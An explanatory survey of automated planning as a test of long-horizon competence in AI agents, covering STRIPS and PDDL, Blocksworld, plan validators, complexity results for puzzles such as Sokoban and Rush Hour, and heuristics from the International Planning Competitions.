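# Procedurally generated planning problems as tests of long-horizon competence in AI agents

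## Planning problems and why generated ones make useful tests

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planning problem consists of a starting situation, a list of available actions and a goal, and a solution is a sequence of actions leading from the start to the goal. Parcel delivery, elevator control and the work of a planetary rover all fit this form. Researchers have written programs to solve such problems since the 1960s. More recently, they have given the same problems to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to test whether a model can work through a long chain of steps that depend on one another. The results help researchers judge which long tasks an AI system could complete without supervision, including harmful ones.

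Most of these test problems are "procedurally generated", meaning a program produces them rather than a person. The program can produce as many new problems as the researcher wants, and a second program checks the answers.

### States, actions and plans

Classical planning, the simplest form, assumes one agent, a fully known start, and actions whose results don't depend on chance. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a widely used set of planning tests for language models, gives the usual definitions. A state is the set of facts, such as "block b is on the table", that hold at a given moment. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end.

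Write pre(a) for the preconditions of an action a, add(a) for the facts it makes true and del(a) for those it makes false. The action is legal in a state s if s contains everything in pre(a), and it produces the state

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which is the old set of facts without the deleted ones and with the added ones. A plan is a sequence of actions in which every action is legal at its turn and the last state contains the whole goal.

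The add and delete lists come from STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), a robot-planning program that Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described in *STRIPS* before they had finished building it. An action changes a few facts and leaves nearly all the others unchanged, and the difficulty was representing those unchanged facts. In an earlier system, which treated planning as theorem proving, the programmer had to supply a special axiom to establish that objects stay where they are when the robot moves, and the system might have to apply it again after every move. In STRIPS, the programmer lists only the facts that an action changes, and the program keeps the rest. "STRIPS" now usually refers to this way of writing actions rather than to the program.

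### Three blocks

Blocksworld is the standard example. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, concede that it has "little direct practical significance" but note that planning researchers have used it more than any other example since the 1960s. Blocks stand on a table, singly or in towers, and a hand can hold one block at a time. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it. There are four actions:

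- pick up a clear block from the table, if the hand is empty
- put down the block in the hand on the table
- stack the block in the hand on another block, if that block is clear
- unstack a clear block from the block beneath it, if the hand is empty.

Suppose block c is on block a, blocks a and b are on the table, and the goal is to have a on b and b on c. Six actions are enough to reach the goal.

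| Step | Action | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | c on a; a and b on the table; hand empty |
| 1 | unstack c from a | c in the hand; a and b on the table |
| 2 | put down c | a, b and c on the table; hand empty |
| 3 | pick up b | b in the hand; a and c on the table |
| 4 | stack b on c | b on c; a and c on the table; hand empty |
| 5 | pick up a | a in the hand; b on c |
| 6 | stack a on b | a on b, b on c; hand empty |

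No shorter plan exists. Blocks a and b must each move to reach their final places, and c must move because a cannot leave the table with c on top of it. Each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to release it.

The instance is awkward because the goal has two parts, and an agent that completes either one without regard to the other has to undo it. An agent that starts with "a on b" takes c off a, puts it down and stacks a on b. Now b cannot go onto c until a comes off again. An agent that starts with "b on c" can do so in two actions, but a is then at the bottom of a three-block tower, and the agent has to take b off again to reach it. Either way, the full plan takes at least ten actions. The six-action plan clears a first, then puts b on c, then puts a on b. Researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman's *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*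 (1973). Planners of the early 1970s that took goals strictly one at a time failed on it, but most later planners handle it easily.

The ten-action plans are wasteful, but they are legal and reach the goal, so they are acceptable in satisficing planning, where any valid plan counts as a solution. Optimal planning requires a plan with the lowest possible cost, which means the shortest plan when every action has the same cost. Only a six-action plan would qualify here.

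### Domains, instances and generators

The four actions make up a domain: the fixed rules of a family of problems. The three blocks with their starting positions and goal are one instance of it. Researchers write both in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which a committee devised for the first planning competition in 1998. The stack action looks like this, with question marks in front of the variables:

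```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?top ?under)
  :precondition (and (holding ?top) (clear ?under))
  :effect (and (on ?top ?under) (clear ?top) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?top)) (not (clear ?under))))
```

The instance goes into a separate file:

```
(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocks)
  (:objects a b c)
  (:init (on c a) (ontable a) (ontable b)
         (clear b) (clear c) (handempty))
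  (:goal (and (on a b) (on b c))))
```

Any fact missing from the starting list counts as false. *PDDL*, the committee's manual (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), says the language should express the "physics" of a domain and offer no advice on how to solve problems in it. Nothing in the two files above suggests clearing `a` first. The words also carry no information for a planning program. Patrik Haslum's guide for the Australian National University, *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, says that predicates such as "on" have "no intrinsic meaning" and that the meaning of "on" depends entirely on which actions change it and where it holds at the start.

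A generator is a program that writes new instance files. The software library AMLGym, for example, gives a Blocksworld generator three numbers: the number of actions in the domain, the number of blocks, and a seed for the random choices. Changing the number of blocks is one crude way to control difficulty. *PDDL Generators*, by Seipp, Torralba and Hoffmann, collects such programs for more than thirty domains. A poorly designed random procedure can favour some arrangements over others, so Slaney and Thiébaux wrote their own generator to make every arrangement of the blocks equally likely.

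A generator can supply a practically unlimited number of new problems. With the hand empty, three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, five blocks in 501 and ten blocks in 58,941,091. Choosing one arrangement as the start and another as the goal gives more than 10¹⁵ ten-block instances, so no collection of training text contains solutions to more than a tiny fraction of them.

### Checking the answer

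A validator reads the domain, the instance and a proposed plan, then simulates the plan one action at a time. Beginning with the starting facts, it checks that each action's preconditions hold, removes the facts the action deletes and adds the new ones. The plan fails if any action is illegal or if the final state doesn't satisfy the goal. The most common validator is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox (2004) built for the third planning competition, where it automatically checked several thousand plans. VAL also reports what went wrong in a flawed plan and suggests repairs.

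Validity is a matter of definition, so a human judge would have nothing to add to the validator's verdict. A validator also does better than an answer key. In one example in *PlanBench*, GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. It first took the red block off a blue one, which was unnecessary, and needed six actions where the reference plan had four. A line-by-line comparison with the reference plan would have marked the answer wrong, but the validator correctly accepted it as a satisficing plan.

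Validators are programs and can contain errors. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) warn that VAL's many speed optimisations make it harder to tell whether it follows the intended meaning of PDDL in every case. This matters less for simple domains such as Blocksworld than for the extensions of PDDL with durations and continuous change.

Once plans have been checked for validity, a system can be scored by its coverage, which is the number of instances for which it finds a valid plan within the set limits. Long and Fox, who organised the third competition, use "coverage" to mean both the proportion of instances solved and how evenly the successes are spread across domains. The spread matters because a good total can hide a complete failure in one domain.

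### Planning or retrieval

A language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment (a "token"), and it writes its answer one token at a time. A reasoning model is a language model further trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. An agent is a model inside software that lets it act, receive the result and act again. To test any of them on planning, the tester supplies the rules and the instance, in English, as *PlanBench* does, or in PDDL, as in *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), and passes the reply to a validator.

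A language model could solve a planning problem by planning, which means working out from the stated rules what each action leads to and choosing accordingly. It could also retrieve an answer by matching the problem to a familiar one and reproducing its solution. Valmeekam and colleagues built their tests because, on everyday tasks such as organising an errand, nobody could tell whether a model was planning or "merely retrieving" from what it had read. The distinction is older than language models. HACKER, the program in Sussman's thesis, kept a library of procedures sorted by type of problem and wrote a new procedure only when nothing in the library applied.

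A model cannot solve a freshly generated problem by recalling a stored plan for that same problem, but it may have learned a recipe that works throughout a familiar domain. New names, larger instances and new rules should each affect planning and retrieval differently, though no single one of these changes can show which the model is using.

Renaming the terms in a planning problem leaves its structure the same. If "stack" becomes "x41" and "holding" becomes "r7" throughout, a classical planner (a program that searches for plans without any language model) is unaffected. A system that plans from the rules should also keep most of its score, while one that relies on familiar words should lose most of it. *PlanBench* includes versions with random strings and versions with misleading words. The small versions have since become too easy to separate strong models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning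 with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the problems in four *PlanBench* sets, two of them with disguised names, without any added planning software.

A model that solves a problem under new names may still have recognized the domain. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning on eight domains disguised with random strings and found that it consistently identified four of them, including Blocksworld, from their structure. It never identified the other four, yet it solved only seven fewer instances of them when they were disguised, so recognition is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A lower score on disguised problems is also ambiguous, because it shows that the model had been using the names, which a competent person would do too. Gemini 3.1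 Pro also reasoned at much greater length on the disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, so some failures may reflect that limit rather than a lack of ability.

The second change is size. The Blocksworld instances in *PlanBench* have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions, about what a textbook might print. Corrêa and colleagues used up to 477 blocks, and some plans took more than 1,000 actions. A system is unlikely to have memorized examples that long, so one that relies on memorized examples should fail beyond familiar sizes, while one that plans should decline more gradually. But any Blocksworld instance can be solved by putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often did this. This method even solves the Sussman anomaly in the minimum six actions, so a correct answer to that problem doesn't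 prove that a model accounted for how the two parts of the goal interact.

*Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, published by Slaney and Thiébaux long before language models, describes simple programs that could plan for ten thousand blocks in a second, with plans never more than twice the shortest length. A very long Blocksworld plan is therefore better evidence that an agent can track the state accurately than that it can search. Larger Sokoban puzzles are more informative, because the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push can make the goal unreachable. Failures on large instances need the same caution as successes, because an agent that understood the problem can still fail through a single mistake at step 800.

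New rules seem to be the most direct test. If the domain did not exist when the model was trained, the training text cannot have contained a recipe for it, and the model has only the description to work from. Some generators produce domains as well as instances, including two that Schwartz and Boockmann built for research on whether the effects of actions can be reversed. However, a new domain can have the same structure as a familiar one. A domain in which wizards carry potions between towers is parcel delivery under another name, and a recipe for parcels will solve it. Rules drawn at random avoid that resemblance but may have regularities of their own, and Schwartz and Boockmann designed their second generator to avoid contrived patterns.

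A model can also fail on new rules because it misread them. *PlanBench* has a separate task that helps identify this problem, in which the model receives a legal sequence of actions and has to state which facts hold at the end. If the model can do that reliably in a new domain but still cannot find a plan, it is more likely to be failing at search than at understanding the rules.

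## Why planning is hard: complexity results from the 1990s and 2000s

A system that understands the rules of a domain may still fail to find a plan, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. Computational complexity theory describes this difficulty by studying how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size.

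### Time, memory and PSPACE

Complexity results concern whole families of problems. For planning, the size n of an instance is roughly the number of facts and actions in it. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in n, such as n² or 10n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that have an efficient algorithm. Exponential growth is much faster than polynomial growth. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

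NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" answer has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a planning instance has a plan of at most n actions, because the plan is the proof and a validator can check it.

PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because a program can reuse its memory, one with only 100 bits can pass through 2¹⁰⁰ different configurations before it has to repeat one. PSPACE includes all of NP, since a program can try every short proof in turn and wipe the memory after each.

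A problem is PSPACE-hard if an efficient program can translate every problem in PSPACE into it. A fast algorithm for one PSPACE-hard problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for everything in PSPACE. A PSPACE-complete problem is PSPACE-hard and is also in PSPACE. "NP-hard" and "NP-complete" are defined the same way for NP. Researchers generally assume that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete problems, and that NP-complete problems are harder than those in P, but Bylander noted that nobody had proved even that P and PSPACE differ.

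### Why plan existence is PSPACE-complete

Bylander studied planning instances in which each fact is a separate variable that is either true or false. A Blocksworld instance with b blocks then has b² + b facts and b³ − b² actions, if one type of action, "move", replaces lifting and releasing. With ten blocks, that is 110 facts and 900 actions.

The first half of the proof shows that polynomial memory is enough. With n facts there are 2ⁿ possible states. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, because cutting out the loop would shorten it, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ actions. The algorithm doesn't store the whole plan, which could take far too much memory. To check whether state T is reachable from state S in at most N actions, it tries every halfway state M. For each one, it checks whether M is reachable from S in at most N/2 actions, then reuses the same memory to check whether T is reachable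 from M in at most N/2. Halving 2ⁿ gets down to a single action after n rounds, so the algorithm holds only about n states at once, each taking n bits. It's extremely slow, but its memory use grows only as about n².

The second half shows that planning is as hard as anything else in PSPACE. The proof uses a Turing machine, a standard simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape of squares, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. Bylander encoded the machine as a planning problem. Some facts record which symbol is in each square, and others record the head's position and the machine's internal state. Three actions carry out one step of the machine. The first combines the head's position and the symbol under it into one fact, the second changes the symbol, and the third moves the head. The goal is a fact that becomes true only when the machine accepts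 its input. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts, and the number of actions defined in the problem is only about the number of rules times the number of squares.

A binary counter shows how long such plans can get. Its n digits are facts, with false for 0 and true for 1. Each digit has one action, which sets that digit to 1 and all lower digits to 0, and is legal only when that digit is 0 and every lower digit is 1. The start is all zeros and the goal is all ones. With three digits, the plan runs through 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111, which takes seven actions. Exactly one action is legal at each step, so n digits need 2ⁿ − 1 actions. An instance with thirty facts and thirty actions fits on a page, but its shortest plan has 1,073,741,823 steps.

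Planning stays PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. If no action can make a fact false, the problem is only NP-complete, because a plan never needs more actions than there are facts. If preconditions also never require a fact to be false, finding a plan takes polynomial time.

The complexity of planning is still not fully known when every action has a single precondition and a single effect. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. It is NP-hard, but nobody knows whether it belongs to NP, and the answer may depend on whether shortest plans can be exponentially long. A computer search proved that shortest plans can have up to 29 actions with five facts, out of a conceivable 31, and up to 39 with six facts, out of a conceivable 63. The six-fact search took about two weeks. Planning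 is already PSPACE-complete when actions have two preconditions and one effect, a result that disproved a conjecture of Bylander's.

### Sokoban, Rush Hour and sliding blocks

Bylander's proof uses a planning domain built for the purpose. Several ordinary puzzles turned out to be just as hard.

In Sokoban, a warehouse worker on a square grid has to get every box onto a storage square. The worker moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it, provided the square beyond is free. The worker can't pull boxes. A box in a corner is therefore stuck for good, as are two boxes side by side against a wall.

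Culberson (1997), in *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete*, used these stuck positions to simulate a Turing machine in a Sokoban puzzle. One component is a one-way passage containing a box. The worker can cross it in one direction and leave the box on its storage square, but crossing the other way pushes the box to a position it can't be moved back from. Other components open and close passages, and which passages are open records the symbol on each square of the tape. The worker's route follows the machine's computation, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when the machine accepts. Unlike in the levels people play, the boxes never move more than a push or two from their storage squares.

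In the puzzle Rush Hour, the aim is to get one particular car out of a crowded car park. The commercial version has a six-by-six board, with cars two squares long and trucks three. Each vehicle moves only forwards and backwards along its own row or column. Flake and Baum (2002), in *Rush Hour is PSPACE-complete*, proved that deciding whether the car can get out is PSPACE-complete when the board can be any size. Their proof needs only three devices built from vehicles (two switches and a crossover), and they pointed out that it also works for any other puzzle in which all three can be built.

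In general sliding-block puzzles, pieces of different shapes slide in a tray. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Generalized Common Shape Puzzles* (2023), the complexity of these puzzles had been an open question since Martin Gardner raised it in the 1960s. Hearn and Demaine settled it in *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems*. The puzzles are PSPACE-hard even if every piece is a domino and the goal is just to move one of them. If every piece is a single square, a polynomial-time algorithm can solve the puzzle.

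Their method, constraint logic, is simpler than building a Turing machine. It starts from a network of points joined by arrows, each with a weight of 1 or 2. The arrows coming into any point must have a total weight of at least 2. A move reverses one arrow, provided this rule still holds everywhere, and the question is whether some sequence of moves can reverse one chosen arrow. Two kinds of point are sufficient:

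- An AND point has arrows of weight 1, 1 and 2. The heavy arrow can point outwards only if both light ones point inwards.
- An OR point has three arrows of weight 2. Any one of them can point outwards as long as at least one other points inwards.

Hearn and Demaine showed that such networks can test whether "quantified" logical formulas are true, which is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. One such formula is "for every x there is a y such that exactly one of x and y is true". For each "there is", the network contains a part where the solver can set the variable either way. For each "for every", it contains a part where the solver has to satisfy the rest of the formula with the variable false, store that success in a one-bit memory made of AND and OR points, undo the intervening moves, and satisfy the rest of the formula again with the variable true. Solutions are long because these rounds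 multiply, so ten nested "for every" variables require 2¹⁰ of them.

The last step is to build AND and OR points from puzzle pieces. In the domino version, each point becomes a small walled patch of dominoes. A domino sliding out of the patch corresponds to an arrow pointing in, and leaves a gap so other dominoes can move. In an AND patch, the output domino can slide in only after both input dominoes have slid out. Hearn and Demaine also made crossings out of AND and OR points, so building the two patches in a new puzzle completes most of a hardness proof. They built both patches for Rush Hour and for Sokoban without fixed walls. In Science News' *Logic in the Blocks*, Hearn said of sliding-block puzzles, "You can build computers out of them," and concluded that nobody should expect a simple theory of how to solve them.

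Later work simplified the pieces further. In *Limits of Rush Hour Logic Complexity*, Tromp and Cilibrasi (2008) proved that Rush Hour stays PSPACE-complete even when every car fills two squares. They also searched every board up to six by six in which each car fills one square and a single square is empty. The most moves any solvable board required was 12 at three by three, 40 at four by four, 199 at five by five and 732 at six by six. The growth looks exponential, but they could not prove that it is. In *1 × 1 rush hour with fixed blocks is PSPACE-complete*, Brunner, Chung and colleagues later proved that the game with one-square cars is PSPACE-complete when some of the blocks cannot move.

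### Long plans and hard search

These puzzles can have exponentially long solutions and are also hard to solve. The two properties are separate, and a benchmark that measures difficulty by plan length alone does not distinguish between them.

The Tower of Hanoi requires very long plans but no search. It has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, all stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. The other n − 1 disks have to be on the spare peg before the largest can move, and afterwards they have to move again. The smallest number of moves, T(n), is therefore 2T(n − 1) + 1, which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks need 1,023 moves and twenty need 1,048,575.

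A simple rule gives every move needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with n disks. Each odd-numbered move shifts the smallest disk one peg in a fixed cyclic direction, which depends on whether n is odd or even. Each even-numbered move is the only legal one that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A person following the rule never has to look ahead and mainly needs patience and accuracy. This is one reason language models' results on the puzzle caused a dispute in 2025.

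Blocksworld plans are short, but finding the shortest one is hard. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, counted picking up and putting down a block as one move, so unstacking everything and rebuilding takes at most 2m moves for m blocks. They proved that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard. The special case in which the goal fixes the position of every block is as hard as the general problem. Several prominent planning researchers they had asked beforehand disagreed about this case, with some thinking it obviously easy and others obviously difficult.

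The difficulty comes from what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. Suppose a is on b and c is on d, and the goal is a on d and c on b. Blocks a and c each occupy the place where the other has to go, so one of them must first move to the table, which adds a move to the plan. In a large instance many deadlocks overlap, and one move to the table can resolve several of them. Choosing the best set of such moves is as hard as finding the fewest arrows to delete from a network so that no cycle remains, a well-known NP-complete problem. Without deadlocks, a simple procedure finds a shortest plan by moving a block to its final place whenever possible, and otherwise putting a block on the table if the goal puts it on no other block. The Sussman anomaly, the most famous example of awkward planning goals, contains no deadlock and is therefore one of the easy cases.

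Small changes to the rules of blocks world can make it much harder. Gupta and Nau found that if table space is limited and the blocks have different sizes, even the shortest plans for some instances are exponentially long. The Tower of Hanoi, which has three places on the table, is one example.

Helmert (2006) did the same kind of analysis for the domains of the 2002 and 2004 planning competitions in *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks*. Five of them (Depot, Driverlog, Rovers, Satellite and Zenotravel) involve jobs such as moving crates by truck or scheduling observations. A planner can find a plan in any of these domains in polynomial time by dealing with one part of the goal at a time, but finding a shortest plan is NP-hard. In FreeCell, based on the card game, finding any plan is NP-complete, and in Pipesworld, which is about pumping oil products through pipelines,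 it is at least NP-hard.

Airport, where aircraft taxi along segments of runway and must keep a safe distance, is PSPACE-complete. Some of its competition instances use realistic data from Munich Airport. Helmert also reports that Airport remains PSPACE-complete even if at most one action is legal at any time, which leaves the planner with no choices to make and no search in the usual sense. It is still hard to tell whether the forced sequence of moves ever reaches the goal, and no known general method is much quicker than following the sequence. PSPACE-hardness is therefore not a reliable sign that a domain tests search.

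| Problem | Worst-case length of a shortest plan | Finding any plan | Finding a shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, n disks | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | Simple rule for each move | Same rule |
| Blocksworld, m blocks | At most 2m moves | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Depot, Driverlog, Rovers, Satellite, Zenotravel | Polynomial | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Sokoban, Rush Hour, Airport | Exponential | PSPACE-hard | PSPACE-hard |

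The last two columns also affect how to compare planners. Helmert (2001) asked whether to prefer a planner that finds shorter plans but takes more time, and suggested that complexity results can help in domains where plans are easy to find but optimal ones are too hard to find. In those domains, it seems unreasonable to penalize a system heavily for plans that are somewhat longer than optimal.

### Worst cases and typical cases

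A hardness proof shows that, if the usual assumptions are right, no efficient algorithm solves every instance, though most instances may still be easy. The proof concerns how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so it doesn't apply to a board of fixed size. For example, the standard Rush Hour game includes a puzzle that is difficult for a person, with a supplied solution of 43 moves. But Fogleman (2018), in *Solving Rush Hour, the Puzzle*, used a computer to compile a database of every "interesting" starting position on the standard board.

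Classical planners have also done much better in practice than the theory might suggest. *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2005) describes a vast increase between 1998 and 2004 in the size of the benchmark problems that planners could handle. The main technique was to estimate the distance to the goal by assuming that actions never make a fact false, which turns a hard problem into one of Bylander's easy ones. The estimate can be badly wrong, but it was a good guide in many of the common benchmarks.

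Random instances are often easy. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1996), Bylander studied instances whose actions have randomly chosen preconditions and effects. When there are few actions relative to the number of facts, most instances have no plan, and a simple check proves it. With many actions, most instances have a plan that a simple algorithm can find. Hard instances are concentrated, if anywhere, in a band between these two regions, where the proportion of solvable instances rises from near zero to near one. Researchers call this change a phase transition, and similar bands occur in many NP-complete problems.

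Bylander's simple algorithms could not show much about the band itself. Rintanen examined it in *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning* (2004), after changing the random procedure to remove the most trivially unsolvable instances. On the hard instances there, a planner that translates the problem into logic and runs a general-purpose solver on it outperformed two planners based on heuristic search. So the ranking of planners can depend on where the test instances come from. It's unclear how far these results apply to domains like Sokoban, whose actions follow a regular pattern instead of being generated at random.

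### Does hardness show that language models cannot plan?

It is tempting to argue that planning is PSPACE-hard, that a language model does only a limited amount of computation, and that language models therefore cannot plan. The first two steps are correct. A model does a bounded amount of work for each token, and this grows at most polynomially with the length of the text so far. If the number of tokens is also at most polynomial in the size of the instance, the whole run takes polynomial time. Such a model cannot correctly decide every planning instance unless P equals PSPACE. (If the model picks its tokens at random, the conclusion needs a slightly different assumption, which researchers find about as safe.)

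Failing on some instances doesn't show that a system can't plan, because the same limit applies to people and to every planner that stops after polynomial time, including the classical ones. Bylander stressed that the results hold whatever the planner's design, whether it deliberates, reacts or adapts old cases, and observed that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations.

Given enough time and memory, a classical planner that searches exhaustively will solve any instance or prove that it has no solution. A language model has no such guarantee, even on small instances where exhaustive search would finish in seconds. A limit on output length also prevents it from solving some easy problems. For example, a model limited to 65,536 output tokens cannot list all the moves for the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi, even if it can apply the rule without error.

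Complexity theory is least helpful in explaining the failures that researchers usually observe. *PuzzleJAX* (Earle, Todd et al., 2025) tested language models and simple search programs on human-written grid puzzles, many of them related to Sokoban. The games were often difficult for the models, but manageable for people and relatively easy for tree search limited to a million positions. PSPACE-hardness is a worst-case result, so it can't explain why a model fails on an instance that a basic search program solves quickly.

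## Planning competitions, 1998 to 2023

Classical planners became much better at hard problems partly because their developers competed with one another. In the International Planning Competition (IPC), research groups submit planners, and the organisers run them all on the same problems. The first competition took place in Pittsburgh in 1998, and the 2023 competition was the tenth to include a classical planning track. Torralba and Croitoru write in *Planning Systems and the IPC* that most of the work on efficient planners has come from people hoping to win an IPC award.

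### What the competitions rewarded

Five planners took part in the 1998 competition. The organisers had meant to score them with a formula that combined plan length and planning time, but they dropped it because it gave odd results. There was no agreed way to weigh a poor plan against no plan at all. For example, only HSP (Heuristic Search Planner) found a plan for one parcel-delivery problem, but that plan had 112 actions, and a rival planner later found one with 37. The organisers reported on the International Planning Competition website that they had not found a clear-cut winner.

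*Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) traces how the scoring changed. The first competitions mostly scored planners by coverage. In 2004 and 2006, the organisers counted the domains in which a planner beat all its rivals, and in 2008 they introduced a score for plan quality.

The organisers also separated optimal from satisficing planners in 2004, which was controversial at the time. Torralba and Croitoru explain that an optimal planner must prove that no better plan exists and is usually much slower, so a single ranking would penalise it for offering that guarantee. An "agile" track, which rewards speed and ignores plan length, followed in 2014.

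Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, give the scoring rules for that year:

- In the optimal track, a planner had 30 minutes per instance and earned one point for an optimal plan.
- In the satisficing track, it also had 30 minutes, and earned the cost of a reference plan divided by the cost of its own best plan. A ten-action plan for the three-block problem would earn 6/10.
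- In the agile track, it had five minutes. A plan found within one second earned a full point, and a plan found after T seconds earned 1 − log T / log 300. A planner that took 17 seconds therefore earned about half a point.

A learning track began in 2008. Programs train on instances from a domain and then solve new instances from it. The fourth edition, in 2023, used ten familiar domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban. For each domain, learners had 24 hours to train on about 100 easy instances and were then tested on 90 new ones, a third of them hard. The winner, GOFAI, scored 508.5 out of 900. LAMA, an older planner that does not learn, scored 517.6, and another non-learning planner scored 574.1. The track was not a fair test of neural networks, because the organisers had cancelled the version with graphics processors and one entry designed for them had to run without them. Researchers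 have since used domains from this track to test language models.

### Graphplan and logical solving

Four of the five planners in the 1998 competition were based on Graphplan, an algorithm that Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst had developed a few years earlier. Graphplan builds a chart in layers. The first layer contains the facts that hold at the start, the second contains every action those facts allow, the third contains every fact that could hold after one step, and so on.

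Graphplan also marks pairs of facts or actions that cannot occur together. In the three-block problem, "a is clear" and "the hand is empty" could each be true after one step, but the only way to clear a is to lift c, which fills the hand. Graphplan therefore marks the two facts as incompatible, which rules out picking up a at the second step. Once a layer contains every goal fact and no two of them are incompatible, the program searches backwards through the chart for a plan. If it finds none, it adds another layer and searches again.

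BlackBox, one of the four, built the same chart but translated it into a logical formula. The formula has a true-or-false variable for each possible action at each step, and it has a solution exactly when a plan with that many steps exists. Deciding whether such a formula has a solution is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, for which other researchers had already written fast general-purpose solvers. For the three blocks, the formula first has a solution at six steps.

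Both methods find a plan with the fewest steps, where a step can include several actions that do not interfere with each other. To guarantee this, the program must first rule out every shorter plan, which is often the slowest part. A chart of every possible action also takes a lot of memory on large instances.

### Estimating the distance to the goal

HSP was the only planner in the 1998 competition that did not use Graphplan. It searched forward from the initial state and used a heuristic, an estimate of how far each state is from the goal, to decide which states to explore. A programmer can write such an estimate by hand for a single puzzle such as Sokoban, but HSP had to calculate one for any domain from the PDDL description alone.

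It used the delete relaxation, the simplification mentioned earlier, which ignores each action's delete list (the facts the action would make false). In the relaxed problem, a block that moves is in both its old place and its new one, and a hand that picks something up still counts as empty.

HSP estimated the cost of each fact separately. A fact that already holds in the current state s costs nothing. For any other fact p, the cost is

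cost(p) = min [1 + Σ cost(q)],

where the minimum is over all actions that add p, and the sum is over the preconditions q of the action. In words, p costs one action plus whatever it takes to make that action legal, using the cheapest action available. The estimate for the whole state is the sum of the costs of the goal facts, which is why researchers call it the additive heuristic.

In the three-block problem, blocks a and b start on the table with c on a, and the goal is to have a on b and b on c.

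| Fact | Cheapest action | Cost of its preconditions | Cost of the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| b in the hand | pick up b | 0 | 1 |
| b on c | stack b on c | 1 (b in the hand) | 2 |
| a clear | unstack c from a | 0 | 1 |
| a in the hand | pick up a | 1 (a clear) | 2 |
| a on b | stack a on b | 2 (a in the hand) | 3 |

The two goal facts have estimates of 2 and 3 actions, which add up to 5. The shortest real plan has 6 actions. The estimate omits putting c down, because in the relaxed problem the hand still counts as empty after lifting c.

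The additive heuristic can also overestimate. After the correct first move, which is to lift c, five actions remain but the estimate rises to 7. The formula counts putting c down three times, because the hand must do this before it can pick up a, before it can pick up b, and before b can go on c. The only other legal first move is to pick up b, which wastes time because b has to go back on the table. The estimate after that move is also 7, which is correct, so the heuristic gives no reason to prefer lifting c.

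Fast Forward, which Jörg Hoffmann entered in 2000, avoids the repeated counting. It constructs a plan for the relaxed problem and uses the number of actions in that plan as the estimate, so an action that serves several purposes counts once. Because finding the shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard, Fast Forward accepts any reasonably short one.

Even the shortest relaxed plan can be misleading. After lifting c, it has five actions, which matches the real distance to the goal. After picking up b, it has only four, although the real distance is seven. The estimate is too low because b can go straight onto c, and the relaxation ignores that a is then at the bottom of a taller tower. A planner that followed only this estimate would wrongly pick up b first.

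Planners therefore combine the estimate with search. Fast Forward searches outward from its current state until it finds a state with a lower estimate, moves there and repeats. If it gets stuck, it switches to a broader search that always explores the most promising state found so far. According to Torralba and Croitoru, planners with delete-relaxation heuristics, particularly Fast Forward, solved problems in 2000 that had been completely out of reach. These heuristics did less well when the 2002 competition added problems with numerical quantities, probably because ignoring deletions means assuming that resources such as fuel never run out.

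### Landmarks, novelty and portfolios

LAMA, which first competed in 2008, combined Fast Forward's estimate with landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan. In the three-block problem, seven landmarks are false at the start: c in the hand, a clear, c on the table, b in the hand, b on c, a in the hand, and a on b. Lifting c makes two of them true, while picking up b makes only one true. Counting the remaining landmarks therefore favours the correct first move, whereas the relaxed plan favoured the wrong one. In practice, planners find landmarks with approximate methods and may miss some.

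Width-based search prioritizes states that contain something new, such as a fact or pair of facts that no earlier state in the search contained. This helps when the estimate is misleading, because the planner keeps exploring unfamiliar states instead of circling among states that look equally good. LAPKT-BFWS used the method in 2018, and Scorpion Maidu, a joint winner of the satisficing track in 2023, used it alongside other methods.

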